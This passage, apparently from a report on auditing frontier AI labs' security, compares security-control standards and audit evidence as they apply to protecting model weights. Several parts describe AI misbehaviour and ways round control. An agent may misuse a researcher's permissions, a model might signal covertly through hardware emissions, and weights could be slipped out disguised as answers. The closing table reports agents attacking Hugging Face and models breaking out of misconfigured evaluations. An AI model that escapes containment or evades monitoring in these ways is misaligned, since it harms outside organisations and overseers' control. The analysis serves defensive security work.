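| Fair | Inspects a copy of the settings | Reads a screenshot that the lab supplied |
| Poor | Reads a policy or listens to an assurance | Hears from a manager that only 20 people can copy the weights |

The assessor then gives each control one of seven standard outcomes. Two count as success: "effective" and "alternate control", which means that the organisation met the objective in another way. "No visibility" means that the assessor could not see enough to judge, as would happen if a lab's cloud provider refused to answer questions. An organisation fails the whole maturity level if even one control is "ineffective".

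Exceptions need written approval, compensating controls (safeguards that stand in for the missing one) and a review within a year. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples. In the first, an organisation cannot patch a low-risk server, so it protects the server in other ways and plans to retire it within two months. It can still reach its target level. In the second, an organisation leaves multifactor authentication off a cloud service because it expects users to complain. It cannot reach its target level because it accepts the risk without adding compensating controls.

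The sample size is still open to disagreement. Assessors settle it in consultation with the system's owner, who has an interest in keeping it small. The assessors must state the size in their report, but a board would need some arithmetic to see that a sample of 25 was too small.

Britain's Cyber Essentials has a similar structure. The five topics lead to a requirements document, NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), then to a questionnaire, and for the higher certificate to a set of tests. The NCSC is the country's National Cyber Security Centre. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2*, the version from April 2025, runs to 22 pages, and its tests leave the assessor little to interpret:

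- Software updates: a device fails if it has a flaw with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10 and the vendor's fix has been available for more than 14 days.
- Multifactor authentication: the assessor watches staff log in from an untrusted device or a private browser window, and the service fails if it doesn't ask for a second factor.
- Malware protection: the assessor emails harmless test files to a member of staff, who tries to open them.
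- Administrator rights: a user with an ordinary account tries to run an administrator's program.

The NCSC wants applicants to get the same result whichever certification body they use, which accountants call reliability. The assessor scans every internet address the organisation uses and tests every cloud service, but tests only a representative sample of laptops and servers. Even the complete checks have limits. The scan may skip less common ports (the numbered channels through which programs communicate), and the assessor needs to test each cloud service with only one ordinary user and one administrator.

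A company can still get its certificate if the failures are marginal, make up less than 5 per cent of the tests and don't point to a wider problem. This rule is reasonable for a few laptops with late updates, but it would be dangerous for weights, because a lab's one failed test in a hundred could be the one in which an ordinary account copied them.

IASME, the company that runs Cyber Essentials, reports in its *Important Update* (2026) that a small number of organisations failed the test on software updates, then updated only the devices in the sample and passed the retest. The sampling arithmetic above assumes that the audited organisation doesn't do this.

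Since 27 April 2026, an assessor who finds missing updates must therefore test a second random sample as well. Jisc's *Cyber Essentials Plus* (2026), from a body that provides digital services to British universities and colleges, explains the consequences:

| What happens with the second sample | Result |
|---|---|
| The same flaws appear | The organisation fails and also loses its basic certificate |
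| Different flaws appear | It may still pass, with a written warning |
| The organisation refuses to provide the devices | It fails but keeps its basic certificate |

An organisation that knows it skipped the other devices is better off refusing the second test than taking it. Rules for labs should therefore penalise refusal at least as heavily as failure. They should also drop the 72 hours' notice before the second test. Notice does little harm when the aim is to get laptops updated, but a lab could use it to delete unauthorised copies of its weights.

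According to the IASME update, Cyber Essentials, which began in 2014, added a clear definition of "cloud service" in 2026 to remove ambiguity. The term "access to the weights" may need similar revisions, so an audit standard that relies on it may not be finished quickly.

### What a board still has to read

Advocates of short lists can accept all this and reply that dealing with it is the auditor's job. Directors approve a company's accounts without reading the accounting standards. They could likewise read eight lines, each marked as met or not met, and leave the 17 statements behind each line to specialists.

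A short list for the board can work only if a serious failure in the underlying details changes the result the board sees. A percentage score could hide such a failure, as it can with a long catalogue. The Australian rule prevents this because a single ineffective control means the level is not met. But under that rule, a late review of one exception would produce the same "not met" as 300 people having permission to copy the weights. Directors who saw "not met" every quarter for trivial reasons would probably stop reacting, so the auditor should also name the statement that failed.

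A bigger difficulty is that some of the details are decisions about how much risk to take. The board should decide whether 20 or 500 people may copy the weights, and whether the audit covers a model running at a customer's site. If directors see only the line "access: met", someone else has made those decisions for them, perhaps the research managers whom strict limits would inconvenience most. Two labs could also report the same line with very different limits.

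Under changes IASME recently announced to the British scheme, the board member who signs the declaration must also acknowledge that the organisation is responsible for keeping all the controls in place throughout the certification period. The assessment applies only to the date the certificate is issued. A director who has read only the five headings is therefore accepting responsibility for a year of compliance with rules he or she may not know.

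The board's page could still be short if each line gave the limit, the scope, any open exceptions and the grade of evidence. The line for access to weights might read: "Limit for copying: 20 people. Current number: 18. Both clusters covered, customer site not covered. One exception, closed after six hours. Evidence: excellent; the auditor tried to copy a dummy file and failed." Directors could review eight such entries in one meeting, and this one would prompt them to ask why the customer site was left out.

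## Which controls assume systems, sites and staff that AI labs may lack

A requirement precise enough to audit can still suit an AI lab badly if it was written for a different kind of organisation. The Essential Eight suits government departments whose staff use Windows laptops, and the SL5 draft borrows its building rules from intelligence agencies. A lab trains models on thousands of Linux machines, often in rented buildings, and its staff write new code every day.

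When a control doesn't fit a lab, an auditor can excuse the lab, fail it, or accept a compensating control. Excusing the lab is risky because the threat usually remains. To choose well, the auditor has to know what the control assumes and what the lab has. Outsiders know little about what labs have. For example, Anthropic (2026) publishes a roadmap of its security goals but redacts details that could help attackers. Only its full-time staff, its board and its oversight trust see the full version.

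### Controls written for office computers

The Essential Eight restricts Microsoft Office macros, small programs stored inside documents, because attackers email documents whose macros install malware. This assumes that staff open such documents on managed Windows desktops. A lab's finance and recruitment teams may well do so, and the lab should apply the control to their computers. The control is irrelevant to a training cluster, which normally runs Linux without Office.

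The cluster has a similar problem, though. Researchers have long saved models in Python's pickle format, which can run commands when a program loads the file, so a malicious model from the internet could work much like a malicious spreadsheet. A lab could compensate by allowing only formats that can't contain code, such as safetensors, on the cluster and opening all other files on an isolated machine.

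Allow-lists, which let a computer run only approved programs, are harder to adapt. They assume the set of programs changes slowly, but researchers may change their code many times a day, and AI models now write experiments too. A lab could formally comply by approving the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python scripts. Any script could then run, and an auditor who read only the list of approved programs would not notice.

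Labs can use allow-lists on staff devices, and in May 2025 Anthropic reported doing so. The SL5 draft allows only signed code inside a Weight Enclave, so Thiergart and colleagues propose running AI-written experiments on confined machines outside it. This works for research that needs only a model's answers, but it is harder on interpretability researchers, who need direct access to the weights to study a model's internal workings. Some of the people who check a model's safety would therefore lose their tools for quick experiments, though they could develop their methods on a less dangerous model outside the enclave and bring in only finished code.

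Patch deadlines, such as the 14 days in Cyber Essentials and the 48 hours in the Essential Eight, assume that an organisation can restart its machines at short notice. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and a bad driver update could crash it. But labs save checkpoints, so they can stop a run and resume it. If a lab paused a 90-day run for six hours every 14 days to install updates, the six pauses would take 36 hours, less than 2 per cent of the run. Those pauses are expensive on a big cluster but affordable, so an auditor should not accept training as a general excuse for missing patch deadlines.

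Even a 48-hour deadline may be too slow. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, says the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a working exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A lab could cut the cluster off from the internet, keep normal deadlines for the gateways and login servers that an outsider reaches first, and decide in advance which flaws would justify stopping a run. A cluster that holds model weights would not qualify for the Australian exception for low-risk servers, so the lab would have to prove that the isolation works, for instance by giving testers access to a system just outside the cluster and having them try to get in.

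Short lists of controls include regular backups because most organisations worry more about losing their data than about someone copying it. AI labs should usually worry more about someone copying their weights, since they can retrain a lost model at great cost but cannot take back a stolen one. They still need some backups. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, warns that sabotage could put a lab permanently behind if it came just as AI was starting to automate AI research. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one or two encrypted backups of each important model, protect them as strongly as the original, store the keys elsewhere and set a date for deleting old checkpoints. Testing a backup creates another copy, so staff should do that inside the protected environment and delete the copy afterwards.

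Multifactor authentication assumes a person who can tap a security key or type a code. Much of the access to weights comes from software, such as training jobs and inference servers, which log in through service accounts. A lab could give every employee a security key and still have a service account that opens every checkpoint with a password stored in a settings file. AI agents complicate this because a researcher may log in with multifactor authentication and then leave an agent working overnight with her permissions.

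For machines, the SL5 draft replaces the second factor with a key built into each accelerator, which the chip uses to prove its identity and show what firmware it is running. A lab could also give each job a credential that expires within hours and works only from one machine, and require a person to give approval each time before any software copies weights. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to be keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. These searches might reveal that an agent had misused its permissions, but perhaps only after it had done damage.

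### NIST's assumed baseline

NIST assumes that organisations using its AI overlays already have a cybersecurity programme and a risk management process, as well as the moderate baseline. The overlay for predictive AI may therefore include a control enhancement without the control it enhances. For example, the entry on preventing exfiltration builds on a general control for monitoring and restricting traffic at a network's boundaries. A lab that used only the overlay could write rules against exfiltration without having a well-guarded boundary at which to enforce them.

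This assumption is fair for US federal agencies, which must use NIST's baselines. Labs are mostly young private companies with no general duty to use them, and they may also lack the internal audit teams and independent boards that older firms have. A lab that sells a product to the government may have had it assessed, but the assessment need not have covered the training cluster.

The moderate baseline is also too weak for frontier weights. Federal rules assign it to systems whose compromise would have a "serious" effect, and reserve the high baseline for those where the effect would be "severe or catastrophic." The theft of a model that could help people build biological weapons clearly falls in the second group. NIST assumed the moderate baseline with uses such as sorting job applications in mind, and says it will revisit that assumption after feedback.

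An auditor could address both problems by first checking the baseline, at the high level, on every system that can reach the weights. A lab with gaps would get a list of repairs with dates, and would not get an opinion on the overlay until it had made the repairs.

### When output limits work

Limits on how fast data can leave a network are among the few controls designed with weights in mind, but they also depend on an assumption about the lab. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the network lets out 10 megabits a second, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to copy them. That gives the lab some time to notice.

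If the same servers also answered customers and sent out 4 megabytes of text a second, roughly a million tokens, they would need 32 megabits a second, more than three times the 10-megabit limit. The service would legitimately send out a terabyte, the size of the whole model, in just under three days. If the lab raised the limit to let the answers through, a thief who replaced them with pieces of the weights could take the model in the same time. If the lab kept the limit, more than two-thirds of the text would never reach customers.

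| Arrangement | Limit per site | Time for the weights to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Research site with little output | 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| Research site, if the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 10 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| One site serving all customers | 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |
| Twenty sites sharing the same customers | 1.6 Mbit/s | 58 days from one site; 2.9 days if the thief takes a different twentieth from each |

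Spreading the service over 20 sites helps against a thief who can break into only one of them. But it requires 20 copies of the weights, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the software that all 20 sites run can still steal the weights in three days.

The limit therefore assumes that the weights are kept where legitimate output is small. Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab needs alternative controls elsewhere. They suggest reducing output by combining results inside the enclave or removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. These methods suit internal research better than a chatbot, whose customers want the full answer. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so the draft offers no way to serve the public from it. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether labs could keep running models for users at SL5.

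A lab that serves customers could compensate by also checking the content of outgoing data. Anthropic has a prototype running on its production service that detects tampering with a model by checking whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. A similar check might also make it harder to disguise pieces of the weights as answers, since the disguised pieces would not match what the model would have written. Testers would need to try to get around the check before a lab could rely on it for this.

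### Buildings

The SL5 draft assumes that a lab controls its buildings down to the walls. It draws on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle their most sensitive secrets. All equipment on the SL5 network has to be in such a room, which the draft calls a Red Zone. Red Zones have:

- continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows unless safety codes require them
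- double sets of interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an employee
- shielding against radio signals, and filtered power lines that don't reveal what the machines are doing
- no wireless devices, cameras or microphones
- alarms to which guards respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material

Thiergart and colleagues require a second layer of shielding for racks that process protected models, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

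A lab that rents from a cloud provider can't rebuild the provider's walls or keep its technicians out. It could compensate with a locked hall that no other customer uses, encryption keys that the provider cannot read, and a contract that lets the auditor inspect the site. If the provider refused the inspection, the auditor could only record the Australian outcome "no visibility".

Some labs are taking on more of this themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic said that its own data centres and "bare-metal" deployments, which run directly on the machine without a cloud provider's software layer, were ramping up. It added security goals for both. Anthropic will gain control over these sites, but it will also have to do work that experienced cloud companies used to do for it.

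The building rules also apply to offices where researchers use the protected network. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to data centres in the desert. The SL5 draft therefore allows offices in places like San Francisco, if each is a Red Zone. An office's connection to other sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

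### Staff

Intelligence agencies can vet people using government records that are mostly unavailable to private companies. The SL5 draft has labs imitate government vetting with five grades of staff, a private version of the government's background questionnaire, and interviews with references for the top two grades. Labs would repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited and that labs may need government help. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow enough monitoring.

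Thiergart informally estimates that an extremely high proportion of AI labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them may be irreplaceable in their roles. She also considers government clearances too slow for the industry.

Under the draft's rules, only custodians of the weights, the highest grade, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. To staff one zone around the clock, a lab would need at least nine full-time custodians before allowing for holidays (two people for 168 hours a week, at 40 hours each). People can reach the SL5 network only from Red Zones, so an ordinary researcher would need either to be vetted as a custodian or to have an escort all day. The Task Force will probably have to change these rules if it wants labs to do research on the network.

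The best compensating control for weak vetting is to limit what any one employee can do. Thiergart and colleagues give this as a reason for two-person approval. A lab could also have very few custodians of the weights and ask the government to help vet only them. Researchers would then work through interfaces that never give them the weights.

### Chips

Confidential computing assumes that an accelerator can protect a model even from the computer it is plugged into, but today's chips only partly do this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. An attacker could also combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, even if each is harmless alone.

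Using the technology for all of a lab's research is a bigger step than using it on a few servers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security targets, lists a feasibility study covering all model research and development as still one of several candidate projects in February 2026. The company chose two others. RAND's 2024 estimate that labs could adopt the technology within a year now looks optimistic, at least for research.

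A lab could start with servers that only run finished models, since the programs on those servers change less often. It could also limit the servers to a few larger programs, each of which engineers have checked as a whole for leaks. This would make it harder to combine programs in harmful ways. Until better chips are available, the lab has to rely on guards and tamper-evident racks against physical attacks.

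Some of what the SL5 draft prefers isn't available to ordinary companies. The NSA certifies stronger encryption devices for the government and its contractors, and a trusted supplier programme for chips is closed to firms without government work. A big lab may be able to persuade a chipmaker to add security features to its next design, but a small one probably can't.

| Control | What it assumes | What is publicly known of labs | Compensating control |
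|---|---|---|---|
| Macro restrictions | Staff open Office files on managed Windows desktops | Training clusters normally run Linux | Ban model files that can run code |
| Allow-lists | Programs change slowly | Anthropic uses them on staff devices; research code changes daily | Signed code near the weights, confined machines elsewhere |
| Patch deadlines | Machines can restart at short notice | Training runs are long but save checkpoints | Isolate the cluster, patch its gateways quickly, schedule pauses |
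| Regular backups | Extra copies do little harm | Labs need checkpoints to recover from failures | One or two encrypted copies, guarded like the original |
| Multifactor login | A person is logging in | Training jobs, servers and agents also reach weights | Hardware identity, short-lived credentials, human approval for copying |
| NIST's moderate baseline | A security programme already exists, and a breach would be "serious" | Labs have no general duty to adopt it | Audit the high baseline first |
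| Output limits | Legitimate output is small | Anthropic has limits; labs also serve the public | Serve customers from separate sites and check content |
| Controlled buildings | The lab decides who enters and how the walls are built | Labs rent capacity; Anthropic is building its own | Dedicated halls, the lab's own keys, inspection rights |
| Vetted staff | Employers can check people as governments do | Many staff are not US citizens | Few custodians, two-person approval |
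| Confidential computing | The chip can shut out its host | Current chips do so only in part | Start with finished models, add physical protection |

### Research ideas

All these controls protect files or the machines that hold them. A thief may instead want the research ideas that make a model good, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a list of 44 ways to obtain them, based on a literature review and the judgements of 20 experts. Most come from RAND's list for weights, but six are new:

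- getting information from former employees
- drawing it out of current ones in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model collects insights and passes them on

Output limits are nearly useless for protecting research insights. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would pass through the 10-megabit limit in less than a hundredth of a second, and an employee could also explain it in conversation. The researchers found that an insight's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a fairly compact idea.

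Methods are worth protecting because better ones have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but a stolen method could improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Using the method requires chips, data and capable engineers, so methods are worth less to a criminal gang than to a rival lab or a state.

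RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing research so that few people know all of it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the lower levels of protection mostly extend normal company security, while the upper ones could restrict remote work, travel and communication. Thiergart warns that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government programmes would make labs prohibitively unproductive. AI assistants can also undermine compartmentalisation by searching the whole codebase and showing a user material from a project she should not know about.

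The short lists from security agencies suit insights better than weights, because insights sit on laptops and in email and chat. Restricting macros, for example, could prevent malware from reading a researcher's notes. A standard that covers only weights might excuse a lab from these office controls, so it should state clearly that a pass does not cover the lab's insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could reasonably protect weights at level 4 and insights at level 2, in which case the auditor would need to give two separate opinions.

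### What labs say they have in place

Anthropic has published the most detail. When it activated its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, allow-lists on staff devices and preliminary output limits. The controls were aimed mainly at non-state attackers, and Anthropic's policy at the time did not cover threats from employees who could request access to systems that process weights. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals, so meeting Anthropic's standard did not necessarily mean reaching SL3.

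Anthropic currently aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", though it says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It intends to complete "a strong majority" of its listed security improvements by July 2027. That may be late by its own estimate, since it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 draft is for labs approaching that point, which could come well before the Task Force's target dates for SL5.

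OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said less about what is in place. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a "High" security standard without specifying which attackers it should stop. It also requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached "Critical" capability or that OpenAI expects to reach it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but finds the details vague or missing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection roughly equal to SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for AI that could do research with hardly any human involvement. It did not state which level Google had reached.

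Outside estimates of labs' security levels agree fairly well. In May 2025, Thiergart judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier labs at roughly SL3, which matches the press report on OpenAI and Anthropic from unnamed sources. None of these estimates is based on a published audit, and people in a small field may be repeating one another.

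The essay also shows why a single number can mislead. It counts Anthropic's allow-lists as an SL4 measure but its output limits only as progress towards one, because Anthropic enforces those limits in the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Yet in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed the source code of its Claude Code program and information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model. None of these incidents involved the theft of weights, but they suggest that a lab can have some SL4 controls and still get basic settings and supplier access wrong. Because the levels are cumulative, an auditor should not let those controls make up for such failures.

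### The advantage of being new

Labs also lack some things that make security harder. Older organisations often depend on software that nobody updates any more, or on machines too old to support modern login methods. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so they have had less time to accumulate such systems. Training clusters can be easier to manage than office computers. If thousands of machines start from the same software image, engineers can test an update once and install it everywhere, and an auditor can check every machine against the image automatically.

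New firms may also find it easier to change their systems. While developing its prototype for checking outputs, Anthropic added digital signatures to all the text its models send within its systems. A bank with forty years of software might need years to do something similar.

This argument applies less to Google DeepMind, which is part of a much older company. A lab that grows fast can also become disorganized quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of model that labs keep for internal use, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Each has its own weights, and a lab that makes dozens of them in a year could lose track of some long before its software is old.

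Exemptions should also have an end date, because what labs can do may change within months. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments for working without outside connections, although it had not focused on their physical security, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

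## Whether passing an audit predicts resistance to attack

A lab that passes an audit has met the audit's criteria, but its board also wants to know whether it is harder to steal from than a lab that fails. Insurers and researchers have looked for this link outside AI labs, mostly at ordinary firms targeted by ordinary criminals. AI labs have bigger security budgets than most of those firms and face more dangerous attackers.

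### Insurance claims by certified firms

The most quoted evidence for short lists of controls comes from Cyber Essentials, and the reported reduction in insurance claims has grown over time. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that small and medium-sized firms with the certificate were 60 per cent less likely to need to make a cyber insurance claim. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants wrote for Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), cites 80 per cent fewer claims. By late 2024 the figure was 92 per cent, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance. A UK government press release cites the 92 per cent as "proving it works".

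The 80 per cent figure is the easiest to interpret, because it compares certified organisations with others that held the same insurance policy. The 92 per cent figure comes from the company that provides the scheme's free insurance, which only certified organisations can get. The uncertified organisations in that comparison must therefore have come from another group, which the post does not describe.

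The firms with free cover are also small. According to *Insurance Cover*, a page by the vendor CyberSmart, they must have a turnover under £20 million and certify their whole organisation, and the policy pays out at most £25,000.

Careful firms may be more likely to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, less than 1 per cent of the more than 5 million that could have. DSIT's evaluators accept that the certified organisations may have been more security-minded to begin with, and many of those organisations thought they would have put the controls in place even without certification.

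If the certificate and its controls made no difference, the 80 per cent figure would mean that certified firms were five times less likely to claim than other firms anyway. The 92 per cent figure would mean they were more than twelve times less likely. A fivefold gap is conceivable between the keenest 1 per cent of firms and the rest, but a twelvefold gap is so large that the controls probably do some good, unless the comparison group was unusual.

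An insurer could use its existing data to learn more about whether the controls reduce claims. In DSIT's survey, 35 per cent of users said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. These firms did not certify mainly out of an interest in security, so if they also make few claims, that is stronger evidence that the controls work.

But insurance claims are a poor measure of espionage. A company files a claim only when it has noticed a loss and wants compensation, and a lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

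### Known flaws at four small firms

The scheme's supporters also say that its controls deal with 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. The figure comes from work at Lancaster University, which *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, describes in detail.

The researchers picked 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 in a public database for 2013 and 2014. They then studied a finance firm, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel, by reviewing their networks and settings and interviewing staff. At least one of the four was exposed to 137 of the flaws. Two researchers, working independently, judged what would happen to each flaw if the firm had all five Cyber Essentials controls:

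| Result | Flaws | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 (69.3%) | The controls would deal with the flaw |
| Partly mitigated | 40 (29.2%) | In 38 cases the firm had to wait for the vendor to release a fix; in the other two it relied on blocking known malicious websites |
| Not mitigated | 2 (1.5%) | The hardware or software had a flaw that nobody could fix |

The 99 per cent is the sum of the first two rows. That is generous, because a firm waiting for a vendor's fix has little protection from attackers who already know about the flaw. The wait may not matter much for an ordinary firm, since most criminals use tools that appear after a flaw becomes public. But a state agency with its own zero-day exploits can attack before any fix exists, so those 38 flaws, more than a quarter of the 137, are the ones a lab should worry about.

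The researchers ran no attacks because they did not want to disrupt small businesses that had no separate test systems. They also assumed that the firms would follow the rules almost perfectly and install every update on time. In audit terms, they examined the design of the controls and assumed their operating effectiveness. They left out malicious insiders, phishing and advanced targeted attacks.

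They also found that updates helped against more flaws than any other control, and access control helped against the fewest. A lab should not copy this ranking, because it applies to remote attacks with off-the-shelf tools, and a thief after model weights may prefer to use an employee's login.

### Questionnaires compared with claims

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the large American insurance broker Marsh McLennan, covers a wider range of organisations. Marsh McLennan had clients answer hundreds of questions about their security, then matched the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including incidents that clients reported but that cost the insurer nothing.

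For each control, the analysts divided the chance of an incident at organisations without it by the chance at organisations with it. A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

| What the organisation said | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Its tools enforce secure settings and reapply them | 5.58 |
| It manages administrator rights on staff computers with a dedicated tool | 2.92 |
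| It aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| It aims to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 |
| It requires multifactor authentication for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| It requires multifactor authentication for all administrator access | 0.85 |
| It requires multifactor authentication for remote logins, administrators and its most sensitive data | 1.44 |

The top result, for secure configuration, is weaker support for putting that control on a short list than it looks. 96 per cent of organisations said they had the control, so the ratio depends on the few that did not, and those few probably lacked other controls too. The analysts looked at each control separately and warn that the ratios cannot be added or multiplied.

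The two rows on fixing flaws also suggest that general carefulness explains part of the pattern. Fixing critical flaws quickly should help more than fixing high-severity ones quickly, because critical flaws are worse, yet the ratio for critical flaws is lower. This is probably because an organisation that quickly fixes even high-severity flaws is well run in general. Both questions are also about the organisation's target for fixing flaws, which it may not meet.

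The 0.85 for administrators is stranger, since it means that organisations with the control had slightly more incidents. Multifactor authentication is unlikely to have caused them. Organisations with more to lose may both adopt it and attract more attackers, or the difference may be chance. Marsh McLennan treats the 0.85 as no discernible effect and emphasises the 1.44 for organisations that use multifactor authentication everywhere. If that is right, a lab that requires it of employees but leaves gaps elsewhere may gain less protection than it would expect from its checklist.

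Marsh McLennan (2025) has since repeated the exercise and found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a material incident. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that organisations now differ in how well they have deployed the basic controls, rather than in whether they have them. This supports auditors who check operating effectiveness, though the data still cover only insurance clients and the incidents they noticed.

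### What inspectors found at defence contractors

American defence contractors are the nearest precedent for a lab that vouches for its own compliance with a long list of security requirements. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must by contract meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which NIST drew largely from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) checked whether contractors met the security requirements for this information. The auditors chose 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17, for example because a contract had expired or the firm kept the information on government systems, and found deficiencies at the remaining nine. Contractors had failed to use multifactor authentication,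 enforce strong passwords, fix known vulnerabilities or limit access to what people's duties required. Most short lists of security controls include these basics, and the firms had failed at them despite being held to a longer list.

Nine firms are too few to represent 12,075, and the auditors did not choose them by a statistical method. Nor did they set out to show that the missing controls led to thefts. The audit notes that 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, but it does not identify which of them had been following the rules. The audit is therefore good evidence that firms don't always do what they have promised, but weak evidence on whether doing so would have stopped an attacker.

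The Pentagon had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contractors held the information. The DoD Inspector General found similar problems at research contractors in 2022. Five had no automated controls on removable media, four left inactive accounts open, and contracting officers had again not checked compliance. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023), some of the inspector general's recommendations had gone unfulfilled for more than 1,500 days by October 2023.

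The Pentagon's main answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), introduced in 2020. Contractors were to assess themselves from November 2025, and many would need an outside assessment from 10 November 2026 (MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, 2026). On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments. Suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for auditors (Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, 2026). A five-person company told Congress it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any necessary repairs (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

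The suspension also removed a chance for researchers to compare incidents at contractors that outsiders had assessed with incidents at those that had only assessed themselves. For now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some assessments by its own staff. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* suggests that those self-assessments may be unreliable. It found that 96 per cent of contractors were confident that their scores would survive scrutiny, but only 29 per cent had the supporting records that the survey asked about. Kiteworks sells compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such a gap.

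The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and rely less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

One of CMMC's biggest problems is marking and separating protected information, which would be easier for labs. Contractors told Congress that officials mark this information so inconsistently that firms end up securing everything, and that engineers can't remove the sensitive details from a drawing without making it unusable. Model weights are separate files, so a lab could mark them far more easily than its research ideas.

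### Breaches after a pass

An outside assessment does not rule out a serious breach. Target, an American retailer, was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, thieves entered its systems with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, reached the tills and took about 40 million card numbers. Such and colleagues cite the case as an example of a supply chain attack.

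That standard focuses on the systems that handle card data, and the thieves entered elsewhere. Target also had software that raised alarms about the malware, but its staff did not act on them in time. An assessor in September could have confirmed that the software was in place, but it was harder to check whether anyone would respond to an alarm during the Christmas season.

If every breach counts as proof of non-compliance, no breach can count against a standard, and a board learns nothing about its own risk from the claim that "no compliant company has been hacked." Defenders of a standard often argue that a breached company must have stopped complying by the time of the attack, and investigators sometimes show that it had.

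Short lists of controls have had similar failures. *Mind the security gap* (Cooper, 2023) examines high-profile compromises of British organisations that held Cyber Essentials. Organisations with a management-system certificate may also lack basic controls. Of the 53 organisations in DSIT's survey that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the modest assurance that an ISO 27001 certificate gives.

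### Incidents at AI labs in 2026

Nobody has compared audit results with break-ins at AI labs, which are too few and too secretive for such a study. What they have had is a series of public incidents:

| Incident | What failed | Relevant control | How an auditor could have found the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July | Containment of the agents | A strict list of network addresses that agents may contact | Try to reach an outside address from the agents' environment |
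| Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations | Settings of the test environment | Secure configuration, and the same list of addresses | Check the settings before each run, since a yearly visit could miss the faulty one |
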